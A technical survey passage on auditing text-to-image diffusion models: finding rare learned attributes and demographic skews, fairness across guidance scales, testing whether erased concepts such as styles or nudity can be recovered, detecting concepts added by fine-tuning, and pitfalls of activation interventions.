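*RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for attributes that a model has learned but rarely shows for a given prompt. Unlike DiffLens, it doesn't need a list of groups to start.

For each prompt, Sreelatha and colleagues generate 5,000 pictures and train a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck activations. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations both from a small set of features and from the full dictionary, so the small set tends to represent broad concepts. They search only those 2,048 broad features because the finer ones often split a concept into fragments, such as a person's left and right eyes.

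Each feature gets a minority score,

$$s_i = d_i\,(1-\nu_i),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the share of pictures in which the feature is active and $d_i$ measures how unusual those pictures are. To calculate $d_i$, they average the CLIP encodings of the pictures, weighted by the feature's activation, and measure the distance from the average of all the pictures. Both terms are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

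Suppose one feature for "a photo of a doctor" has a frequency of 0.06 and a distinctiveness of 0.7, which gives it a combined score of 0.66. A noisy feature with a frequency of 0.01 and a distinctiveness of 0.1 scores 0.10, although it is rarer. When Sreelatha and colleagues ranked features by frequency alone, 62.5% of the top features had no recognisable meaning, compared with 20% under the combined score.

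A language model describes each high-scoring feature from the pictures that activate it most, and two vision-language models then check how often the described attribute appears. Averaged over ten professions, the attributes appeared in 20.5% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% from SDXL. The attributes included female doctors, but also doctors in framed portraits. For "a photo of an assistant", SDXL had a feature for cats and dogs, and animals appeared in 15% of the pictures. An auditor working from a list of protected groups would not have looked for animals.

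To test whether a simpler search would work as well, Sreelatha and colleagues also grouped SDXL pictures by their CLIP encodings and took the ten smallest groups. Across six professions, the attributes found this way appeared in 44% of pictures on average, compared with 18% for those RAIGen found. (The paper gives the first average as 37%, but its results for the individual professions average 44%.) The small groups often mixed several attributes, which made it hard to tell what was rare about them.

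People agreed that the attributes were uncommon. Each of 25 participants looked at ten random pictures per profession and counted how many showed each attribute. The average count ranged from 0.70 for chief executives to 2.64 for sheriffs.

This evidence supports only claims about association, because none of it comes from intervening on the features. Sreelatha and colleagues make the attributes more common by rewriting the prompt to mention them and sampling pictures at random from the old and new prompts. The mixture is more balanced, as expected when about half the pictures come from a prompt that names the attribute. This confirms that the model can draw the attribute when prompted to. Testing whether the feature itself produces the attribute would require changing the feature while keeping the prompt fixed.

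Under default settings, 95.6% of the doctors SDXL generated were White. A negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid, reduced that share substantially, but Black doctors made up most of the difference and East Asian doctors little of it. An auditor who tracks only the largest group's share could therefore mistake a new imbalance for a solution.

RAIGen's search is also limited to what the diffusion model has learned. When a language model suggested underrepresented groups, such as non-binary cashiers, the suggested attributes appeared in only about 2% of the profession pictures. RAIGen may find no feature for a group that the diffusion model cannot draw.

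### Demographic associations in objects

A picture can carry demographic associations even if it contains no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for pictures of eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and teddy bears. They compared plain prompts with prompts that named a group, such as "car for women", and generated 20 pictures for each combination, 8,000 in all. A vision-language model recorded attributes such as colour and body type.

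They measured how far naming a group shifted the distribution of these attributes, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. "For middle-aged" shifted it least (0.222 on average), followed by "for White people" (0.234). "For elderly" shifted it most (0.302). In 26.6% of the combinations, all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. For example, some models made every laptop for women rose gold.

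Choi and colleagues conclude that supposedly neutral objects most resemble those intended for middle-aged and White people. But adding "middle-aged" to a prompt may change the image little because the models attach few visual associations to the word. The image would then stay close to the default, regardless of which group the default suits. Comparing these prompts with a neutral addition, such as "for people", would help distinguish between the two explanations.

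The intervention shows that group names change the objects in the pictures in stereotyped ways. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes in the prompt reduced the differences between groups but also made the pictures within each group more alike.

### Guidance as an intervention

The guidance scale is an easier target for an intervention, because it is a single number that many users can change. Guidance can also make a skew much larger than it is in the unguided model. Under ideal conditions, guidance with scale $w$ samples pictures $x$ from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, where $c$ is the prompt. Raising $w$ therefore favours pictures that are especially typical of the prompt according to the model.

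Suppose the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and the prompt "doctor" fits its pictures of men twice as well as its pictures of women. The ratio of men to women is $2^w$ to 1, so men make up 67% of the pictures at $w=1$, 89% at $w=3$ and over 99% at $w=7.5$. Real models may not follow this curve, because pictures within each group vary in how well they fit the prompt, and the sampler does not draw exactly from the ideal distribution.

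Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the two sources of skew. Let $Q^w$ be a group's share at scale $w$, $T$ its target share and $w_{\text{ref}}$ a reference scale, which is 1 for an ordinary model. Then

$$Q^w - T = \underbrace{\bigl(Q^w - Q^{w_{\text{ref}}}\bigr)}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{\bigl(Q^{w_{\text{ref}}} - T\bigr)}_{\text{model bias}}.$$

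With a target of 50%, the generated images of doctors at $w=3$ have a total bias of 39 points, of which 22 come from guidance and 17 from the model. Separating the two sources is useful because a model balanced at one guidance scale can become unbalanced at another.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, StayFair, changes the empty-prompt pass. Guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and empty-prompt estimates, so if the estimate for "doctor" leans male and the empty-prompt estimate does not, guidance multiplies the lean. StayFair shifts the encoding of the empty prompt along the direction from "female" to "male" so that more of the lean cancels in the subtraction. They choose the size of the shift by searching for a value that gives nearly the same group shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales.

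This keeps the shares stable but does not make them equal. A model that draws 67% men at $w=1$ should stay near 67% at higher scales, which would still fail a parity test. Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal distribution keeps its group shares if the guidance function has the same distribution of values in every group. Their proof extends to the pictures actually generated only in a Gaussian setting. Shifting the empty prompt is an approximation without that guarantee.

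### A cheaper model of the attribute's path

Auditing a range of guidance scales takes many runs, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small causal model to predict how perceived masculinity changes during denoising. They decode the intermediate state at every step and use CLIP to score it from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). The model, a transformer, learns to predict the next change in the score from the denoising step, the guidance scale and up to 25 earlier scores. It can then simulate the scores for a whole run without generating an image.

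They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts: a portrait of a lawyer, a friendly librarian in a cosy library, and a lead scientist in a lab coat and goggles. For each prompt, they ran 1,000 seeds at six guidance scales, trained the transformer on 800 of the seeds and held back 200. They then compared the simulated and real final scores at eight guidance scales, from 2 to 20, that they had not used in training.

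To judge each difference, they repeatedly resampled the real scores and measured the distances between the resamples. A setting passed if the simulated scores were no further from the real ones than the 95th percentile of those distances. Of the 24 settings, 18 passed, whereas a perfect simulator should pass in roughly 23. All eight lawyer settings passed, while the librarian and the scientist each failed three. The largest distance was 0.093, for the scientist at a scale of 20, which is far above the highest scale used in training.

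A real run takes 5.035 seconds, including the CLIP score of the final picture, and a simulated run takes 0.259 seconds. But each prompt's training and held-out data require 6,000 real runs, which take about 8.4 hours, not counting the time to score the intermediate states. Auditing eight scales directly with 1,000 pictures each would take 11.2 hours. The simulator therefore saves little time on a single audit of one prompt and becomes worthwhile when the auditor wants many more samples or scales.

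The simulator can be used for interventions on guidance because the user sets the guidance scale $w$ before the run and nothing in the run influences it. The scores observed at $w=8$ are therefore the scores that setting $w=8$ produces, so a model that reproduces them correctly predicts the result of that intervention.

The same argument fails for a state halfway through, because runs with nearly the same score at one step can end very differently. For example, if high scores usually go with short hair and a beard, raising the score by changing only the hair may not have the effect the simulator predicts. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be wrong about such interventions. The model can't replace the prompt switches and activation edits that show when demographic attributes lock.

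### The fairness gap and its uncertainty

For prompt $c$ and guidance scale $w$, Rahman and colleagues define the fairness gap as the distance between the average masculine score $\rho(w,c)$ and a reference $\rho^*(c)$, here 0.5. The audit uses the largest gap over the chosen scales:

$$\Phi = \max_w\,\lvert \rho(w,c) - \rho^*(c)\rvert.$$

They allow a gap of 0.10. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for $\Phi$ lies at or below 0.10 and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Smith and colleagues found that most studies lack such a pass mark.

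| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Verdict | With StayFair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | Fail | 0.162 to 0.263 | Fail |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | Fail | 0.338 to 0.439 | Fail |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | Inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

The lawyers scored as strongly masculine and the librarians as strongly feminine. StayFair roughly halved the lawyers' gap but narrowed the librarians' gap only a little. The remaining gaps don't contradict Kim and colleagues' claims, because StayFair is meant to keep shares steady as guidance changes and can leave the model's own bias in place.

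The result for images of scientists is harder to interpret. An average score near 0.5 can mean equal numbers of clearly masculine and clearly feminine people, or many people whom CLIP cannot classify as either. Goggles and lab coats may make the second explanation more likely. An auditor would need the full distribution of scores to distinguish these cases, and would also need to know how often CLIP is wrong.

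The width of the intervals comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. With $K$ guidance scales, $N$ samples per scale and an error rate of $\alpha$, the margin is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

For 8 scales, 1,000 samples and an error rate of 10%,

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 160}{2000}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.075}{2000}} \approx 0.050.$$

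A margin of 0.02 would require $N = 5.075/(2\times 0.02^2) \approx 6{,}300$ samples per scale. Even then, if the estimates stayed the same, the scientists' intervals with and without StayFair would both still include 0.10. The interval would run from 0.098 to 0.138 without StayFair and from about 0.07 to 0.11 with it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it allows for the most variable scores possible. If the standard deviation of the scores were 0.2, a normal approximation with the same allowance for eight scales would give a margin of about 0.016 from 1,000 samples. For prompts like the lawyer one, where most scores are high, a method that uses the observed variation could match the precision of Hoeffding's inequality with far fewer runs.

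All the samples behind these verdicts come from the simulator, so drawing more of them cannot remove the simulator's own error. The margin of 0.05 covers chance variation in the simulator's output but not its difference from Stable Diffusion, which reached 0.093 in the fidelity test. An error of that size would not change the lawyer and librarian verdicts for the standard model. It might change the lawyer verdict with StayFair, because an error of just over 0.06 would bring the lower end of that interval below 0.10.

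For a direct check, the auditor could use the simulator to find the guidance scale with the largest gap, then run the real model on 1,000 fresh seeds at that scale alone. This would take about 84 minutes and give a margin of 0.039. The model has to pass at all eight scales, so a clear failure at this one would be enough to fail the audit.

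## Can an audit show that an erased concept is still there?

Developers use concept erasure to remove artists' styles, copyrighted characters and nudity from a model, because retraining it from scratch without the unwanted pictures would cost too much. Some methods fine-tune the weights until a prompt that names the concept no longer steers the model towards it. Others calculate new cross-attention weights directly, so that the concept's name leads to something harmless. A few leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time the model generates an image.

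Developers usually test erasure by prompting for the concept and counting how often a classifier finds it. A low count does not prove removal, as SAeUron shows. In this method, Cywiński and Deja suppress a concept's sparse-autoencoder features at every denoising step. They tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. When they erased a style, the classifier failed to find it in 96.8% of the pictures generated from prompts for that style, and it still recognised other styles 98.7% of the time. Objects were harder to erase. The classifier missed the erased object in 84.2% of pictures and recognised other objects in 90.1%.

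SAeUron suppresses a concept using an autoencoder and changes none of the diffusion model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the autoencoder gets the concept back in full. Cywiński and Deja criticise fine-tuning methods for often masking concepts instead of removing them, but by that standard their own method masks them too. SAeUron also holds up well against prompts optimised to bring the concept back, so resistance to such prompts does not prove that a concept has been removed.

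Methods that edit the weights often change few of them. According to *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the cross-attention weights that many methods edit make up 2.23% of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. Editing these weights can cut the link between a word and a picture while leaving the rest of the network able to draw the picture. The share of weights changed is not enough to show whether the network has kept that ability, so an experiment is needed to find out.

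### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept very unlikely however the run is steered. The finished pictures may look the same in both cases. A model that no longer draws dogs will usually produce some other sensible picture for the prompt "image of a dog", but diffusion models also produce sensible pictures for strings of random letters.

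To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues made it easier for edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce the erased concept. In one test, the original model ran for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. In another, they added extra noise after every step, which lets a run depart further from its usual path, and kept the picture that CLIP rated closest to the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

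| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (calculated cross-attention edit) | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (fine-tuned cross-attention) | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE (repeated calculated edits) | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO (two-stage fine-tuning) | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
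| Gradient ascent (training against the concept) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance, and gradient ascent looks like destruction. The methods that erased concepts most thoroughly also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. When Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the edit, gradient ascent tended to replace the erased concept with the same neighbouring concept, while the ESD methods produced a variety of substitutes. They warn that the division is not absolute. STEREO, for example, resembles destruction until it is given an image already ten steps into denoising.

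The finishing test has a weakness because the original model provides part of the answer. After ten steps the run has reached $t = 0.8$, and some attributes are already hard to change. The 3.2% result for gradient ascent shows that not every model turns the half-finished picture into the concept. But gradient ascent trains a model to avoid the concept and harms the model in other ways, so the resulting model is a poor substitute for a healthy one that never learned the concept. The extra-noise test provides less of the answer, although keeping the best of several pictures raises its success rate.

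Deng and colleagues use a similar finishing test as their main evaluation and also build its signal into their erasure method, which edits both self-attention and cross-attention. They report audit scores 3.84 times better than the strongest competitor's. A method trained against an audit can learn to pass it without removing everything the audit was meant to detect, so a different audit would be a more convincing test.

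### SAE-Audit in five stages

SAE-Audit, the method in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, supplies only a single fixed direction, which is much less than a half-finished picture. Suppose a developer has erased the concept of cats from a model.

In the first stage, the auditor looks for suitable test cases, starting with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with "dog" instead of "cat". Four pairs for each of five kinds of scene, with ten seeds per pair, give 200 cases. The auditor keeps a case only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model draws no cat for the cat prompt. The auditor uses three kinds of scene to build the intervention, one to choose its strength and one to test it.

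In the second stage, the auditor ranks 38 blocks of the U-Net by how much the original model's activations differ between cat and dog prompts, and keeps the top three. The researchers ran the whole audit once under each of two ranking rules. The consistency rule divides the average difference by its variation across cases, and the relative-size rule divides the same difference by the usual size of the activation.

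The third stage trains a sparse autoencoder for each chosen block on the original model's activations only. Each autoencoder can then express both models' activations in the same features.

The fourth stage looks for cat features that the erasure weakened. For each feature, let $\mu_N$ be the average cat-minus-dog difference in the original model, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_E$ the average difference in the edited model. The score is

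$$V = A\,(1-R), \qquad A = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}, \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{(limited to between 0 and 1)}.$$

$A$ is high for features that respond reliably to cats, and $R$ is the share of the response that survived the erasure. In a made-up example, a feature with $\mu_N = 2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\mu_E = 0.2$ has $A = 4$ and $R = 0.1$, so it scores 3.6. If $\mu_E$ were 1.8, the feature would score only 0.4, because the erasure would have left it almost intact. The auditor takes the ten highest-scoring features in each block and combines them into a direction, weighting each by its $\mu_N$.

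In the fifth stage, the auditor adds this direction to the edited model's activations at every grid position and at all 50 steps, but only in the prompted pass. A control run is identical except that it puts the same weights on other, randomly chosen features. The researchers call a concept recovered if the cat direction outperforms the random one in a paired statistical test and its success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher.

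### What came back

The researchers combined 13 concepts with six erasure methods, giving 78 pairs. In 11 pairs, the edited model still drew the concept so often that too few suitable cases remained to test whether it could be recovered. The other 67 went through the full audit.

| Kind of concept | Pairs audited | Recovered, consistency rule | Recovered, relative-size rule | Recovered under either rule |
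|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Erased objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 pairs, but erased styles and copyrighted concepts came back in only 14 of 39. The mean success rate was 0.40 under the relative-size rule and 0.21 under the consistency rule, compared with 0.02 for random directions under either rule.

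The total of 40 is generous because each pair had two chances on the same test scenes. The researchers also let early test results influence some design choices, and they describe all of these experiments as exploratory.

A detector can also report a concept that a person would not recognise. Under the relative-size rule, repeated frames filled the bicycle pictures, and software found the requested person in only 1% of these pictures, versus at least 99% of those from the original and erased models. When the researchers gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as an alternative to the label for the painter Georges Seurat, one erasure method's success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the rate for the original model's Seurats fell only from 0.88 to 0.75. The injection had mostly brought back dots rather than Seurat's style. Some failed cat pictures likewise contained fur but no cat.

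### Tests on fresh pictures

The researchers then ran three tests, fixing the whole procedure before generating any test pictures. Two used cats erased with UCE, and the third used English springer spaniels erased from FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer.

| Test | Original model | Erased model | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats in new scenes, detector | 21 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
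| Cats in the requested scene, three human raters | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Spaniels in FLUX, detector | 26 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

Cats erased with UCE had a success rate of 76% in the exploratory set but only 15% (7 of 48) in the new scenes, which misses the researchers' own 20-point threshold. Part of the drop arises because the exploratory audit kept only cases in which the original model had drawn a detectable cat. The new test kept all 48 cases, and the original model drew a detectable cat in only 21 of them, so the seven successes equal a third of the original model's total. Seven successes against none would also be unlikely by chance, so the effect looks real but much smaller than the exploratory figure suggests.

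The human ratings are more favourable than the detector's results. Raters accepted a picture only if it had a recognisable cat and the right setting and arrangement. They accepted half of the pictures made with the cat direction and one in twenty of those made with a random direction, although both sets did equally well on setting and arrangement. Raters recognised a cat in 18 of the original model's 20 pictures, so the detector's cutoff may be strict enough to miss many real cats. The sample is small and covers one concept and one erasure method.

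The FLUX result is weak. Three extra spaniels in 48 pictures could easily be chance, and the edited model drew six without any intervention. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's average score rose 0.035 more with the concept direction than with the random one. That is hardly enough evidence to conclude that the method also works on transformers.

### Retained or supplied?

Even a flawless recovery would not prove that the edited model kept the concept, because the injected direction comes from the original model. If a cat appears, the edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats and lost only the link to it from the word "cat", or the auditor may have supplied the missing knowledge along with the direction. The researchers leave this open.

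There is some reason to think the edited model contributes a lot. The direction consists of at most 1,280 numbers in each of three blocks, and it is the same at every position and step. It therefore cannot specify where the ears go or how the animal sits, so the edited model must supply those details. But a model that has lost the concept of a cat can still draw dogs and other furry animals, and it might produce a passable cat by combining what it learned about them with the added direction.

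Several of the paper's checks narrow the possibilities but don't settle whether the direction reconnects old knowledge or brings in new knowledge. Across the 67 pairs, injecting cat-like features that the erasure had left intact had a mean success rate of 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the weakened ones, so the choice of direction matters. In an earlier version of the audit, the researchers added the cat direction while prompting for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 for a random direction. The direction can evidently do the job of the word "cat" by itself, but that would be expected under either explanation.

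The evidence that the erasure weakened these particular features is also less certain than it seems. The two models follow different trajectories, so a cat feature may be weak in the edited model only because its half-finished picture contains no cat. When the researchers gave both models identical half-finished pictures, the chosen features were still much weaker in the edited model. But the ranking changed a lot, and the old and new lists of ten features shared only two to four per block.

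The length of the injection also matters, because a direction that acts at all 50 steps keeps supplying the concept until the picture is finished. In a set of 72 audits, mostly under the consistency rule, injecting throughout gave a mean success rate of 0.24. Injecting only during the first 25 steps gave 0.19, and only during the last 25 gave 0.09. Most of the effect therefore remains when the auditor stops halfway and the edited model completes the concept unaided. This is only weak evidence that the model retained the concept, because by then the picture already contains much of it. The effect of timing also varied between concepts. For one Seurat pair, the last 25 steps gave 0.88 and the first 25 only 0.06, which makes sense if the injection mainly adds dots.

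A cleaner test would include a model known never to have had the concept. An auditor could invent a creature, fine-tune a copy of the model to draw it, derive the direction from that copy, and then erase the creature from the copy. The auditor would then inject the direction into both the erased copy and the original model. If the creature appeared in both, the direction would be supplying it. If it appeared only in the erased copy, that would be good evidence that erasure had left something behind. *Finding Dori* used the same logic when it searched for pictures that the model had never memorised.

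Other audits face the same problem. *TINA+* (2026) searches for a route to the erased concept without using text, and it has to suppress spurious routes that do not fit the diffusion process. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) test whether light fine-tuning brings a concept back, but fine-tuning can also teach the model the concept again after it has been erased.

Failure to recover a concept doesn't prove it was removed either, because the audit may have changed the activations in the wrong direction or at the wrong block. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, SAE-Audit recovered none of 14 pairs. Adding the average difference between the original model's activations, without selecting features, met the recovery threshold in 9 of those pairs under the relative-size rule, although it brought back brushwork more than composition. In a comparison on the new cat scenes, choosing features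 by SAeUron's rule gave 21 successes in 48, while SAE-Audit's own rule gave 8.

### Counting the cost of a push

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, asks instead how likely the edited model is to produce the concept by itself. If $E$ is the event that the concept appears, the measure is

$$\mathcal{B}(E) = -\ln P(E).$$

A concept that appears in 10% of runs has a barrier of 2.3, and one that appears in 0.1% has a barrier of 6.9. Suppose an auditor pushes the run a little at each step, by $u_t$, so that it always ends with the concept. The smallest possible average of $\tfrac12\int \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt$ is exactly the barrier, $\mathcal{B}(E)$. The measure therefore counts everything the push contributes. If a tiny push brings a concept back, the model could already produce it fairly often without one.

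In practice, Zhu searches for a small push that makes two different image-recognition networks both detect the concept. To check the results, he generated 1,500 ordinary pictures from each edited model with prompts naming the concept and used other detectors to count reappearances. Over 18 pairs of concepts and erasure methods, higher barriers were associated with fewer reappearances (a rank correlation of −0.76). In all 18 comparisons between two methods for the same concept, the method with the higher barrier had fewer reappearances. Eleven of these comparisons involve a method that only steers the run and has a barrier near zero, so the seven between methods that edit weights are the harder test.

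Zhu's estimated barriers are far too high. Gas pumps erased with UCE reappeared in 26% of pictures, which corresponds to a barrier of about 1.3. Zhu's estimate was 286, and it fell to 152 when he let the search run longer. He claims only that the ranking of the estimates is reliable. They can therefore help a developer choose between two erasure methods, but they do not measure how much of a concept remains.

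The counts from ordinary sampling are better evidence of retention than any of the injections. With only the prompt as input, churches reappeared in 85.9% of pictures after erasure with UCE and in 7.0% after RECE. In SAE-Audit's first stage, the edited models still produced the concept in 21% of 15,600 candidate cases. An auditor should begin with a large ordinary sample and turn to injection if the concept never appears. Even if none of 1,500 pictures shows the concept, the true rate for those prompts could still be as high as about 0.2%.

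### Finding concepts that someone added

The opposite problem arises on sites where people share fine-tuned models. There the auditor wants to know whether a user has taught a model to draw, say, a particular celebrity, but often doesn't know which word triggers it. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIA, a method for this case. PAIA needs the base model that the user started from and about ten reference pictures of the concept. It doesn't need a carefully crafted prompt, and it generates no pictures.

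PAIA adds noise $\epsilon$ to the reference pictures and compares how well the two models estimate it:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{tuned}}(x_t) - \epsilon\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \epsilon\rVert^2.$$

A model that has learned the celebrity should improve on the base model more for pictures of the celebrity than for unrelated ones. Yuan and colleagues train an outlier detector on the values of $D_t$ for unrelated pictures and check whether the celebrity's values are outliers.

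PAIA relies on late denoising steps because the prompt has little influence there, so a wrong or missing trigger word does little harm. It also uses early steps because they distinguish concepts better than late ones, which mostly concern fine detail. For the first half of the run, it puts the base model's cross-attention weights back into the fine-tuned model, which reduces the prompt's influence but keeps the other changes from fine-tuning. When Yuan and colleagues tested single steps, those in the middle of the run gave the best accuracy.

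PAIA's accuracy on 690 models from the sharing site Civitai ranged from 93% for film characters and scenes to 97% for cartoons. Those tests contained equal numbers of present and absent concepts, so the figures overstate how useful the method would be for screening. In the celebrity tests, PAIA detected 162 of the 174 celebrities that were present and raised 9 false alarms in the 174 tests where the celebrity was absent. At those rates, if only 1% of the models on a site had learned a particular celebrity, about 15% of PAIA's alarms would be correct. PAIA also confuses closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film. Yuan and colleagues did not test it on models whose makers were trying to evade detection.

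PAIA avoids part of the difficulty with SAE-Audit because it adds no concept direction and measures only how the fine-tuned model differs from its base. But auditors could not use it unchanged to check an erasure. An edited model may accurately estimate the noise in a cat picture because it models fur, eyes and sofas well, so a low error would not show that it can still draw a cat.

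## When can the result of an intervention be trusted?

Every other kind of intervention has ambiguities similar to those in erasure audits. The auditor can check for most of them with a test that requires little more than generating some extra images.

### Leaks around the edit

Editing one layer does not block the other routes through the network. In a U-Net, the skip connections bypass the bottleneck, which is where Tinaz and colleagues made their edits. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a dog appears whenever the total dog signal reaching the expanding half exceeds 0.5, and that 0.4 comes through the bottleneck and 0.6 through skip connections. Zeroing the dog signal at the bottleneck leaves 0.6, so the dog still appears, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the bottleneck does not contribute to it.

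Tinaz and colleagues suspected such leakage but did not test for it. Another of their results is consistent with it, however. Their early predictions of layout worked from all three blocks they examined, not just the bottleneck, and from both the empty-prompt and prompted passes.

Tinaz and colleagues also suspect the empty-prompt pass, but it is a less likely cause, because guidance amplifies an edit unless the edit is made in both passes. They expect transformers, which lack the U-Net's skip connections, to solve the leakage problem. This seems too optimistic for edits to a single block, because each transformer block adds its output to a running total, so the contributions of earlier blocks still reach later blocks unedited.

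When an intervention has no effect, a useful check is to copy in the whole activation from a run that has the concept. If that also has no effect, the null result is evidence about the chosen site more than about the direction. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* reports such a case for nudity erased with ESD-u, a method that does not change the cross-attention weights. Copying the original model's activations into the chosen blocks at every step never brought nudity back. When the researchers chose blocks by their other ranking rule and rebuilt the intervention there, nudity returned in 48% of cases, so the first result alone would have made the erasure look much more thorough than it was.

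A stronger intervention can overcome a leak, but it can also push the layer outside its normal range. In the invented example, removing the dog means lowering the bottleneck's share from 0.4 to −0.1, a value that the layer may never produce in an ordinary run.

### Activations outside the normal range

The layers that follow the edited one learned to handle the activations that arise in ordinary runs. If the edit gives them very different activations, they may produce a grey patch or a blur. A classifier will then fail to find the object the edit was meant to remove, and the auditor will count a broken picture as a successful removal.

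Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how often this happens. They tested three ways of erasing objects with sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a fourth on SDXL Turbo. For each, they recorded how many activation values fell outside the model's original distribution at a typical edit strength. They then used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to check the pictures for artefacts.

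| Method | Values outside the original distribution | Pictures with artefacts | Artefacts with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Qwen2-VL found artefacts in only 1% to 2% of unedited pictures, so the edits did serious damage, though perhaps not all of it came from pushing a concept feature. Cassano and colleagues' formula for SAeUron and SAEmnesia passes on the decoded activation without its reconstruction error, and that omission alone could shift the values. Encoding and decoding with no edit would measure this shift. The omission can't explain the damage from the other two methods, which add a vector to the original activation.

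The last column shows their remedy. They use the autoencoder only to find the patches that contain the object, then overwrite those patches and their neighbours with random patches from elsewhere in the same picture. Every replacement is an activation that the model produced at that step, though it is now in an unusual place. With SAeUron's features, the classifier missed the erased object about as often as before (85% of the time, compared with 87%), and far fewer pictures had artefacts. The artefact rate fell from 98% to 4% when the erased object was a bird, but stayed at 31% for humans.

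The choice of ablation matters for the same reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common kinds: replacing an activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value for another input. Zeros, and sometimes averages, may be values that no real picture produces, but a value copied from another input is at least one the model has produced.

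An auditor can also measure directly whether an edit makes activations abnormal. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* compared each number in the edited activations with its usual range. On average, 0.42% of the numbers fell outside, compared with 0.22% without injection. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a combination can be abnormal even if each number is normal. For example, if two numbers usually range from −3 to 3 and always have the same sign, the pair (2, −2) passes both range checks even though it never occurs in practice. Matched random controls can reveal such damage. In one of the paper's tests, a random push removed the requested truck from 15 of 40 pictures.

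### Features that change with the training run

Results obtained with a sparse autoencoder depend partly on the autoencoder. Yeung and colleagues point out that the reconstruction loss determines what its dictionary represents, and Cirillo and colleagues warn that the dictionary may not contain the concept under audit. An auditor who finds no feature for headscarves therefore can't conclude from this alone that the diffusion model doesn't represent them.

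The features a sparse autoencoder learns can depend even on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the seed shared just 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, which many of the diffusion studies use, depended more on the seed than an older design did.

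Feature stability also depends on the sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 features could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

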